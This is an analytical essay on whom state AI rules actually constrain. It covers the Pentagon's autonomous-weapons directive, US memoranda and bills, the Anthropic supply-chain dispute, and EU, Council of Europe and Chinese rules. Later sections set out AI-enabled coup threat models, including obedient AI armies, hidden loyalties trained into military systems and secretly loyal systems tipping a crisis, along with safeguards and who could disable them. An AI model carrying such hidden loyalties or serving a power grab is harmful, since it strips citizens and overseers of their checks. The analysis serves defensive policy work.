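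The economist John Kay, in *Why lashing governments to the mast will always prove futile*, doubts that such commitments will last long in a democracy. He argues that governments will eventually put voters ahead of them, and that on balance this is good. The Bank of England has been independent since 1997, but this need not count against his argument, since voters dislike inflation and no government has yet had much to gain from ending that independence.

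Levinson also suggests why some limits survive better than others. People care mostly about results, and a procedure such as an independent court will produce many results over many years, some of which they will like, so it is difficult to say in advance who would gain from abolishing it. It is much easier to tell who would gain from abolishing a rule that settles one question. Nobody in 1997 could know which party the Bank's decisions would help over the next thirty years. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act settled little besides the date of the next election, and in the autumn of 2019 every member of parliament could judge whether an early one would suit them.

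## Whom the current rules on state AI bind

Rulers who accepted limits on themselves usually needed something from people who could refuse them, such as a loan, an army or a few dozen votes in parliament. Governments that write rules for their own AI systems seldom need anything comparable, so the model of an officeholder's choice predicts that their rules will mainly bind other people. The four questions, about coverage, timing, release and what the maker wants, can be used to check this prediction.

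### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates it. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the AI provisions of the annual defence act, cite a congressional researcher's example in which a person assesses an area and decides to deploy a weapon that then operates alone.

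Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. Any of them can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need".

The directive covers nearly everyone in the department below its top leaders. An under secretary who wants a new weapon has to persuade two colleagues of the same or higher rank. But the deputy secretary can waive the reviews, and the secretary can have the directive rewritten. The directive slows the department's leaders and causes some arguments, but it does not stop them from getting a weapon they are determined to have. The reviews also help them by checking that a weapon will do what its commander intends, since generals have good reason to fear a drone that attacks the wrong convoy.

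Congress has made the directive harder to set aside quietly. Since the defence act for 2024, the department has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Under the act for 2026, the department must also notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must name the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the department expects it to last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

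This limits the leadership somewhat, because a waiver now leaves a record with people who do not work for the secretary. But if the deputy secretary waived the reviews on 1 March, Congress might not hear of it until 31 March, by which time the weapon could have been in use for weeks. Basumallik and colleagues point to another gap. The department has to report how long it expects a waiver to last but does not have to report extending it, so a six-month waiver could become a three-year one without a new notice.

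The same act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. That threshold makes sense for an office assistant, but it excludes a planning tool used by the secretary and forty aides, which would matter far more to anyone trying to concentrate power.

### Four instructions from the top

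President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. The framework issued with it barred the military and intelligence agencies from certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights or unlawfully suppressing free speech. Agencies could put AI to other risky uses if they first took precautions such as testing the system and training its operators. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions in writing, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical operations.

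Most of the bans placed few new limits on a law-abiding president. Unlawful suppression of speech was already illegal, and the word "solely" let an agency watch a protester if it had a second reason. The ban concerning nuclear weapons went further by requiring agencies to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. A president could still order a launch, but the people needed to carry it out could refuse.

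There is only weak evidence that Biden meant the memorandum to bind his successor. He signed it twelve days before an election in which he was not a candidate, but an executive order of October 2023 had already called for a memorandum within 270 days, so it was simply late. It was also a poor way to bind a successor, since the next president could replace it by signing a new one.

Donald Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers the language models that agencies buy. Suppliers must make them truthful and ideologically neutral, and may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies may make exceptions for national security systems. The order restricts suppliers and the officials who choose between them. An official who asks a neutral model to write a leaflet praising the president does not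 breach it, because the user asked for the partisan judgement. A rule that also restricted how the government uses models would forbid agencies to give them instructions that favour the governing party.

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues note. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier who signs such a contract cannot forbid a use that the law permits.

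The "any lawful use" clause prevents the supplier from asking for limits stricter than the law. It adds no limit on the department, which already had to obey the law. Much therefore depends on who decides what is lawful. Executive Order 14215 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general controlling within the executive branch, and a court may not hear of a secret use for years.

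Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the reviews are meant partly to ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Such a system might well refuse a captain who tried to use it without authority. It would be less likely to refuse the president, who heads the chain of command and has the widest authority in it.

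The memorandum also gave the defence department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. A buyer with several competing suppliers usually gets better prices and some protection if one fails. The government would also lose little if any one supplier refused.

### A supplier that asked for limits

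Anthropic had been supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon when the two fell out in early 2026. The company wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restriction beyond what the law already required. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that American law provides for suppliers whose products might let an adversary spy on or sabotage government systems.

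The government's main reason, a serious one, was that a private supplier should not control military decisions. Armies do not need permission from the makers of their lorries and rifles to fight a particular war. Voters did not elect Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them if they judge badly. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it will keep working when the company dislikes the operation.

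The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the assurances would have restricted it little in practice, and it objected to giving an outsider the power to release it from them. William III accepted Parliament's terms because nobody else could pay for his war, whereas the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI reached an agreement as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. It said that its contract included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the department already reflected both in law and policy. The Pentagon seems to have been willing to write down limits it already recognised.

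The department had used two different laws, so two court cases followed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

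The two rulings are compatible, since a government may have a real security concern about a supplier and also punish it for what it has said. Neither decides whether the department should be free to do what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The argument that suppliers should not set such limits is strongest if someone else sets them, which in the United States would be Congress. Agencies can, for example, buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. Unless Congress forbids it, analysing those records with an AI system may well be a lawful use.

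### What the Senate committee wrote

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

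Section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" with appropriate human oversight, and would write the directive's standard of human judgment into statute. The secretary of defense would have to ensure that operators can switch off a system that behaves illegally or in ways they did not intend. Commanders would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop an attack, but only "when appropriate given system design". The department would also have to give operators a way to report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

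A statute would be harder to lift than a directive, because the secretary would need Congress to change it. Basumallik and colleagues note that the text does not mention the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one.

Other clauses loosen the limit. The research under secretary, or anyone the secretary designates, would approve a weapon before development or deployment after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree. Each approval would last three years and extend to substantially similar weapons. The office that would check performance in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The section would not prevent the rapid deployment of military AI "in a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The United States was at war with Iran when the committee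 wrote this, so the department might have claimed the exception from the first day. By its own terms, the section is also temporary, lasting until the technology needs less direct oversight.

The section would forbid the secretary to use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". In the United States that decision belongs to the president. A ban on handing it to a machine protects the president's control and restricts only a president who wants to give the decision away. Biden's framework had also covered the people who carry out the decision. An earlier defence act, for 2025, declares it national policy to require human action in executing a president's nuclear orders, but a declaration of policy is weaker than a ban.

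The protection against domestic surveillance is weaker still. The secretary could not use AI to monitor, profile or target people in the United States where the Constitution does not permit it, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". That mostly forbids what is already illegal. A later clause limits the whole section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. If the department bought phone records and had a model draw up a list of protest organisers, it could argue that the section does not apply because the list is not used for lethal targeting. The Arms Control Association also found the committee's text less specific on surveillance than the proposals of other Democratic senators.

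Weapons would have to record target data, decision logic and the operator's actions, so that investigators could review an attack. The secretary would also keep a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. Incidents would include any case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed.

The repository would be useful for finding faulty weapons but less useful for finding commanders who misuse reliable ones. If a drone ignores a colonel's instructions and targets a farmer's truck, the event clearly belongs in the repository. If the colonel unlawfully orders an attack on the farmer and the drone carries out the order, the weapon has done what the commander intended, so the event would count only if it broke the rules of engagement, which the colonel's superiors write. Congress would get an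 annual report until January 2037, but the secretary would hold the records.

### Rival bills and the House text

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would go further by treating several uses of AI as "high-consequence", including choosing nuclear targets, supporting lethal targeting and analysing people inside the United States. A senior official would have to certify in writing that a system for such a use had met requirements on testing, legal review and logging. The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first deploying each category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances, and name the accountable decision-makers.

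Notice before deployment gives Congress time to object, but notice 30 days after a waiver does not. The secretary would still choose the official who certifies the system, and Congress would not have to approve anything. Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly introduced their own bills, and the committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's.

The House text leaves more to the department. The secretary would have a year to update the policy on autonomous weapons, which would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. These procedures would help an investigator find the person responsible, but they would restrict the secretary much less, since the secretary would write the policy.

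Votes on the defence bill have been decided mostly by issues other than its rules on autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July over the war with Iran, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, adds that House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In December there was still no final text. Negotiators on a wider spending package ended the weekend of 5 and 6 December without a deal, according to Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, and one member of the House expected the defence bill to appear on Monday 7 December. The final version may keep the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, the House's or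 neither.

### Promises by the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

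These duties fall on the companies. An auditor who found that a company had lost control of a model might protect everyone, including the government, but would have no reason to ask what a ministry did with a model that worked as intended. The commitments are voluntary, so the companies could withdraw, although one that sells to the government would probably hesitate to offend it.

### Europe and China

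The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts governments as well as companies. It bans certain kinds of social scoring and sharply limits police use of live facial recognition in public places. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them.

Suppose a company sells the same facial recognition software to a city police force and to a domestic intelligence service. The police must follow the act when they look for a robber, but the intelligence service need not when it looks for a spy. If the service lends its system to the police to help find the robber, the act applies to that use.

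National governments usually make the first judgement about what counts as national security, and an interior minister could be tempted to treat a protest movement as a national security matter. Courts provide some check. In a 2020 case about phone and internet data, the EU's highest court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, and must take steps to prevent AI from being used to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. On paper this comes closer than any other rule here to restricting an officeholder who wants to stay in power. But the convention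 does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention created no court, and a state can leave on about three months' notice.

China's interim measures on generative AI, which its internet regulator and six other government bodies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their systems from producing content that incites people to subvert the state. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a police ministry can build a model for its own officers without following them. The measures therefore make companies protect the party's hold on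 power. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does cover state bodies, but they need not tell people about the use of their data if that would impede official duties, and higher state bodies are largely responsible for correcting violations.

### The rules side by side

The table applies the questions of coverage and release to the main rules. The two American bills are proposals.

| Rule | Who made it | Whom it binds | Whom or what it exempts | Who can release |
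|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | US defence department | Staff who develop and field autonomous weapons | Some defensive and other listed weapons | Deputy secretary, by waiver; secretary, by rewriting it |
| Duty to report waivers (defence act for 2026) | Congress, with the president's signature | Defence department | Extensions of earlier waivers | Congress |
| National security memorandum (2024) | President Biden | Military and intelligence agencies | Uses outside its lists | Agency AI chiefs, for precautions; any president, for all of it |
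| Order on ideological neutrality (2025) | President Trump | AI suppliers and the agencies that buy from them | Partisan answers that users request; some national security systems | The president |
| "Any lawful use" instruction (January 2026) | Defense secretary | AI suppliers | The department | Defense secretary |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | President Trump | Defence department and intelligence agencies | The president | The president |
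| Senate committee text for 2027 | Senate Armed Services Committee | Defense secretary and department | Non-lethal systems; some deployments in a crisis or war | Congress |
| House text for 2027 | House of Representatives | Defense secretary and department | Whatever the new policy leaves out | Defense secretary, who would write the policy |
| White House accord (September 2026) | White House and AI companies | The companies | Government users | Each company |
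| EU AI Act (2024) | European Parliament and national governments | Companies and public bodies, including police | Military, defence and national security uses | EU legislators acting together |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | National governments | Public authorities in states that ratify it | National defence; most national security activities | Each state, by leaving |
| Chinese measures on generative AI (2023) | Internet regulator and six other government bodies | Companies that serve the public | Internal use, including by the state | The same bodies |

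Rules that an executive made alone tend to bind its staff or its suppliers, and the same executive can lift them. Rules that a legislature or a group of governments helped make are usually harder to lift, but they often exclude defence and national security, where state AI could do most to help someone seize power.

### Rules that cost their makers something

Europe's limits on live facial recognition are the clearest exception. National ministers had to approve the AI Act, and many of them ran police forces that wanted the technology. No single government can lift the limits. Since February 2025, police have been able to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can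 start first and request approval within 24 hours.

The limits were a compromise between the European Parliament, which had voted in 2023 for a complete ban, and the governments, which wanted wider exceptions. Neither could pass the act alone, so the ministers, like Shapiro's landlord, accepted one restriction to get the rest of the deal. They also kept considerable freedom, because the strictest rules apply only to identifying people as they pass the camera. A force that records a march and searches the recording later faces looser rules. The same loophole would trouble the minister and the mayors in the invented agreement on facial recognition.

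The American duty to report waivers is a smaller exception. Trump signed it in December 2025, and it applied to his own department during his own term. He may not have cared much about it, since it was part of a defence act that he wanted for other reasons. It would still be a real limit, accepted in much the same way as Cameron accepted a fixed election date.

It is harder to explain why the Republican senators accepted Democratic text on autonomous weapons. They agreed to put rules on a department that their own president controls, two and a half years before anyone else could control it. They may have wanted to constrain a future Democratic president, though a limit that began in 2029 would have done so without restricting their own. Members of a committee that oversees the Pentagon also gain influence from reports and statutory standards whichever party governs. And the text's exceptions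 are wide enough that the senators may have thought it would restrict the president little.

The long life of Directive 3000.09 also counts against a cynical reading. Barack Obama's administration issued it, Biden's revised it, and Trump's 2026 memorandum ordered an update instead of a repeal. Each administration could have dropped it without a vote in Congress. Military leaders probably keep it because they want weapons they can control, so its survival is better evidence that rules on subordinates can last than that leaders will restrain themselves.

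These published rules may not be representative, because governments keep many of their rules on intelligence and weapons secret, and some of those could be stricter. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a ban constrains an official, who may never have wanted the forbidden use. Several of the provisions described here would let a person stop a machine that misbehaves, but none clearly requires a machine to refuse an unlawful order from a president or prime minister, as the proposals for law-following AI would.

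## How the choice of limit affects the concentration of power

Most current rules on state AI bind an officeholder's staff, suppliers or successors. The main reason to worry about this has three steps, each open to dispute. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. AI that obeys its controller can do the same work without refusing. So a rule that limits everyone except the person at the top leaves that person freer than any earlier ruler, and it may also weaken the people who could have resisted.

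### The people a coup needs

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Officers don't want to fight one another and want to be on the winning side, so a plotter has to make each of them believe that the others have already changed sides. Plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. Sometimes they gather the senior commanders in a room and declare that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander leaves thinking the rest agreed. A small part of the army can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because the government's supporters cannot safely find out how many they are.

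Human soldiers are an imperfect safeguard. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Few took place in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution. Leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power also need supporters, and have to give them reasons they can accept. Coup leaders still need people after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

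### What obedient AI changes

Forethought considers AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves, then use it to hack into an automated army or secretly build their own.

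A leader might get a loyal army without announcing a plan to build one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival country leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state argues that a commander-in-chief's forces should obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, and the gap goes unnoticed until the head of state gives an illegal order.

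A leader could also concentrate power without robot soldiers. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have every opponent's tax returns and building permits checked for offences while leaving supporters alone. AI systems loyal to the leader could replace the staff of bodies that are meant to constrain the leader, such as an electoral commission.

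### Slow adoption and indispensable people

Armies and ministries are cautious buyers, so they may keep human staff long after AI could do the work. Forethought expects some caution but thinks that military competition or a crisis could overcome it. This prediction could be off by many years. But a coup may be possible with much less automation than a fully robotic army.

In an invented example, a leader needs four army units to hold the capital, and each human commander has a one in ten chance of agreeing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If obedient machines replace two of the units, the chance rises to one in 100. If they replace all four, the leader needs no commander's agreement, even if people still run the rest of the army. Real commanders watch one another, so four obedient units in the capital might also persuade others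 to obey.

The objection that a leader will still need many people is stronger for the period after a coup. Drones that can surround a parliament can't run the country's hospitals and ports, and a general strike could do what unpopularity did in Ghana. Forethought expects sufficiently advanced AI and robots to replace those workers eventually, but that would take far more automation than a coup would. Until then, strikers would face a government that didn't need human soldiers to suppress them.

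A leader might also be unable to trust the machines. *Law-Following AI* points out that developers still have no reliable way to make an AI system do what its user intends. An obviously unreliable AI army would deter most plotters, but one that only seemed loyal would not, and its own aims might then determine the outcome.

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He probably meant that he takes the danger seriously but does not think a coup is the most likely outcome.

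### Limits that stop below the top

Rules on subordinates guard against some of these dangers. Strict controls on officers make it harder for a general to seize power, and audits of suppliers may reveal hidden loyalties. These rules make the country safer if the head of state is honest.

Limits on subordinates and rivals do little against a dishonest leader, and they can weaken people who might have resisted. If a defence ministry, worried about mutiny, stops field officers from overriding orders sent to their drones, a colonel who would have refused to send drones against parliament can no longer stop them. If the government also lets only the president's staff use the most capable AI models, to keep the models from foreign spies, legislators and auditors have weaker tools for finding abuses than the president has for hiding them.

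Giving everyone the strongest AI would create other dangers, because terrorists could use it to design weapons or attack power stations. Forethought recommends oversight by several bodies for capabilities like these, but prefers wide access to AI advice on strategy. It regards a single holder as the worst case. Denying a capability to everyone can also work, but only if nobody can remove the safeguards, because anyone who removed them would become the single holder.

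The effect of a duty to obey the law depends on whose interpretation counts, for AI systems as for human officials, but a single AI system could interpret the law for everyone. On the night of South Korea's martial law, legal advisers in different offices gave opposite advice. If every office had consulted the same AI system, they would all have got the same advice. A system that followed the courts and the constitution might have told every unit to stay where it was, while one that treated the president's legal opinion as final would have told them all to go.

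### Limits on successors and rivals

A limit that starts next term protects the public only if somebody else takes office. If the officeholder's chance of staying rises from 30 to 80 per cent, the chance that the rule will restrain a successor falls from 70 to 20 per cent, even if nobody repeals it. A general rule could also cover the officeholder's own next term, but someone strong enough to stay may be strong enough to repeal it.

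The delay also gives the present government time to build what the rule will forbid. Dismantling a surveillance system that thousands of police officers use is much harder than never building it. Such a limit can still be valuable if the likely successor is more dangerous than the present government.

Mutual limits are fragile because the rivals' chances of governing can change. In the simplified bargain between two rivals, both sides gained only if each had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of governing. If AI raised one side's chance from 50 to 65 per cent, that side would want to leave, even if nobody had broken the agreement. To last, a mutual limit should therefore cover uses of AI that could make the contest uneven, such as watching opposition organisers or running the electoral roll.

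### Why willingness may shrink as the danger grows

The simplified model of an officeholder's choice also shows the effect of a rising chance of staying in office. If voters refuse any exemption, the officeholder must choose between a general rule and none. As before, the officeholder loses 10 by obeying the rule while in office, avoids a loss of 10 when an opponent is restrained, and gains 1 from trust, and the rule is certain to survive.

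| Chance of staying in office | Expected cost of obeying | Value of insurance | Value of the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | −5 |

An officeholder who would welcome the rule with a 0.3 chance of staying in power would give something up to avoid it with a 0.8 chance, because they would be more likely to have to obey it and less likely to need its protection.

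The table assumes that the rule doesn't change the officeholder's chances of staying in power. If the rule forbids the tools that keep the officeholder there, the change is sharper. Suppose holding office is worth 20, obedient AI raises the chance of staying from 0.3 to 0.8, and accepting the rule would bring it back down to 0.3. The officeholder's expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 without the rule and 0.3 × (20 − 10) + 1 = 4 with it. Accepting the rule now lowers the expected value by 10. Before the AI was available, when the chance was 0.3 either way, the same rule raised it by 5.

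*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about countries. It suggests that the United States and China could agree, before either has superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), that the winner will share the benefits. Suppose each country values a share of world power at the square root of its percentage. For a country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything, a guaranteed 20 per cent is worth √20, or about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100 = 2. For the favourite, a guaranteed 80 per cent is worth about 8.9 and the gamble 8, so both should sign. But once the favourite has won, keeping everything is worth 10 and honouring the deal only 8.9, so the agreement has to be binding before the result is known.

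Legislators, candidates, generals and company heads don't know who will control the strongest AI in ten years. Presidents are less uncertain, because they already hold office. Early limits are more likely to come from the other groups, and a president may still need their votes or products.

The timing argument would fail if fear of the other side grew fast enough. If an opponent with powerful AI could inflict a loss of 40 instead of 10, and obeying the rule still meant giving up 10, an officeholder with a 0.8 chance of staying would value the rule at 1 − 8 + 8 = 1 and narrowly accept it. But more capable AI would probably also make the power more tempting, and if obeying meant giving up 40 too, the rule would be worth −23. It isn't clear whether the fear or the temptation will grow faster. There is also no good evidence yet that AI is keeping governments in office, and a governing party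 that expects to lose some elections still has reason to want a rule that protects it when it is out of power.

A limit an officeholder accepts early must still hold once the officeholder is stronger. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It thinks they would still help because many people seize power only when it is easy, and because other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also advises designing safeguards that are cheap and cause little delay, so that a leader has no respectable excuse for dropping them.

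### How law-following AI would work

The most developed proposal for limiting the person at the top is law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders no matter who gives them. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and others, proposes giving AI agents legal duties without the rights of a legal person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this combination the paper's central innovation.

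They explain the need for it with the example of a prison. A prisoner must take medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine. A human warden can be sued under federal civil rights law, and the state will usually pay the damages. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute applies only to a "person". He can't sue the state either if it has immunity, and the pharmacy staff were deceived, so he has nobody to hold responsible for the permanent damage to his eyesight.

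*Law-Following AI* favours checks before deployment because punishment after the fact works poorly against governments. Testers would measure how reliably a system follows the law, and an agency could use it only if it scored well enough. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan especially want to test whether a system obeys the law when told to break it. The requirement would resemble the government's existing ban on convicted felons in the army and the FBI. The article also suggests making computer chips that run only certified agents, and having courts set aside official decisions made by lawless ones.

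Lack of legal knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle for AI systems. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. The harder question is whose interpretation a system should use when the law is unclear. If it relies on its own, it may act on a conclusion that no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules on presidents never reach a court. It would also have to ignore some accurate predictions, such as that a judge would take a bribe. Davidson suggests asking how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith.

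In the United States, the president's legal interpretations bind the executive branch. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress may require AI systems that would sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. If Congress may not, a president could get a law-following system to carry out an order it would otherwise refuse by issuing an opinion that the order is lawful.

### Who could switch it off

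Any safeguard can have the same weakness. The table lists who could disable each of the main proposals and how a legislature might move that power away from the officeholder.

| Safeguard | Who could switch it off | How to move that power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to refuse unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain or replace it | Let agencies run only versions that an outside body has tested |
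| Chips that run only certified AI | Whoever issues the certificates | Divide certification between bodies with different appointers |
| Approval of military orders by several people | Whoever can dismiss them | Give them fixed terms and different appointers |
| A court's veto over orders | Whoever can replace the judges or ignore them | Build the court's approval into the system, so that it won't act without it |
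| Logs of the government's AI use | The agency that keeps them | Send copies automatically to a court or the legislature |
| Outside audits | Whoever appoints the auditors and grants them access | Use auditors who report to the legislature |
| AI from two developers, each checking the other | The buyer, by dropping one of them | Require two suppliers by statute |

Forethought offers two designs for military AI. One keeps the ordinary chain of command and gives each junior officer a small group of weapons, so that a general can direct a large force only through many people. The other lets a large force act as a single unit, but only after several people have approved the order. Bigger changes of aim require more approvals, and perhaps a court can veto them.

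An invented example shows how much appointments matter. Suppose an order needs the approval of three out of five officials, and each has a 30 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order. An unlawful order has about a 16 per cent chance of passing. If the president replaces two of the five with loyalists, only one of the other three has to agree, and the chance rises to about 66 per cent. Requiring all five to approve cuts the chance to 0.2 per cent without the loyalists and 2.7 per cent with them. But if each official also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a lawful order, unanimity would block 23 per cent of lawful orders, compared with 0.1 per cent under the three-out-of-five rule.

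On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes the two-developer design, in which one company's system might control a robot while another company's system could shut it down. A hidden loyalty in one system would not be enough unless the other shared it. The design protects best against a dishonest supplier. A president could defeat it by openly ordering both companies to put presidential commands first.

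Logs can alert someone with the power to step in, though they don't stop anything themselves. Government contracts often forbid AI suppliers to keep any data, so a supplier may not know how an agency is using its model. Forethought's list of policy ideas proposes stronger powers for Congress's audit office to examine AI in national security, and a right for whistleblowers in secret programmes to speak to Congress. A president could still order an agency to stop sending its records, but legislators would notice and could refuse the agency money until it resumed.

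### Lost speed

An autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target can endanger the soldiers relying on it, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. A country that slows its forces with legal checks might also lose a war to one that doesn't. Forethought concedes in its policy ideas that some safeguards would slow the government's adoption of AI, and it prefers those that reduce capability only slightly.

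The checks can be stricter for some uses than for others. A missile defence system has seconds to respond, and nobody can carry out a coup by shooting down incoming missiles. An order to send armed robots into the capital can usually wait an hour for a judge. More speculatively, Forethought raises the idea of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers would handle an armed revolt. The ban would be only a small handicap in a foreign war, and it would keep people in the job where the ability to refuse orders matters most. A leader might try to evade it by calling protesters foreign agents, so somebody other than the leader would have to decide who counts as a citizen.

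### Unclear and unjust law

Some law is unclear even to experts. The law of war forbids attacks whose harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula settles how much is excessive. Constitutions have gaps too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, jokes that he is only 90 per cent sure the US Air Force is constitutional, since the constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

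One option is for military AI to do nothing when the law is seriously in doubt. That is safer than obeying whoever claims to be in charge, but it can favor one side. Davidson points out that if a tenth of an army's systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest stayed out of any constitutional crisis, the disloyal tenth could win. A system that stays out of the fighting could still refuse the plotter's orders, warn the legislature and keep guarding the building it was already guarding.

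A clear law can also be a bad one. Filan notes that the United States exists because some of Britain's colonies broke the law, and he worries that AI could make states too stable. Davidson agrees that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much, and that a country can't avoid the choice, because an automated army will respond in some way to a breakaway province whether or not anyone planned it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws.

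Refusing to break the law is different from enforcing it. A military system that won't fire on a peaceful march doesn't have to report every marcher who crosses the road illegally. Governments could limit the duty to refuse to a few grave acts, such as stopping an election, and leave people to argue about the rest.

Law-following AI would offer little protection in a country where the ruler writes the law, because the ruler could change the law before giving the order. Hungary's governing party had the votes to replace the country's constitution in 2011, and a law-following system would have accepted the new one. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents may come to write and interpret law, and that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle. An officeholder might then need to control only the AI that drafts the rules, because other AI systems would follow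 them.

### Capture by one faction
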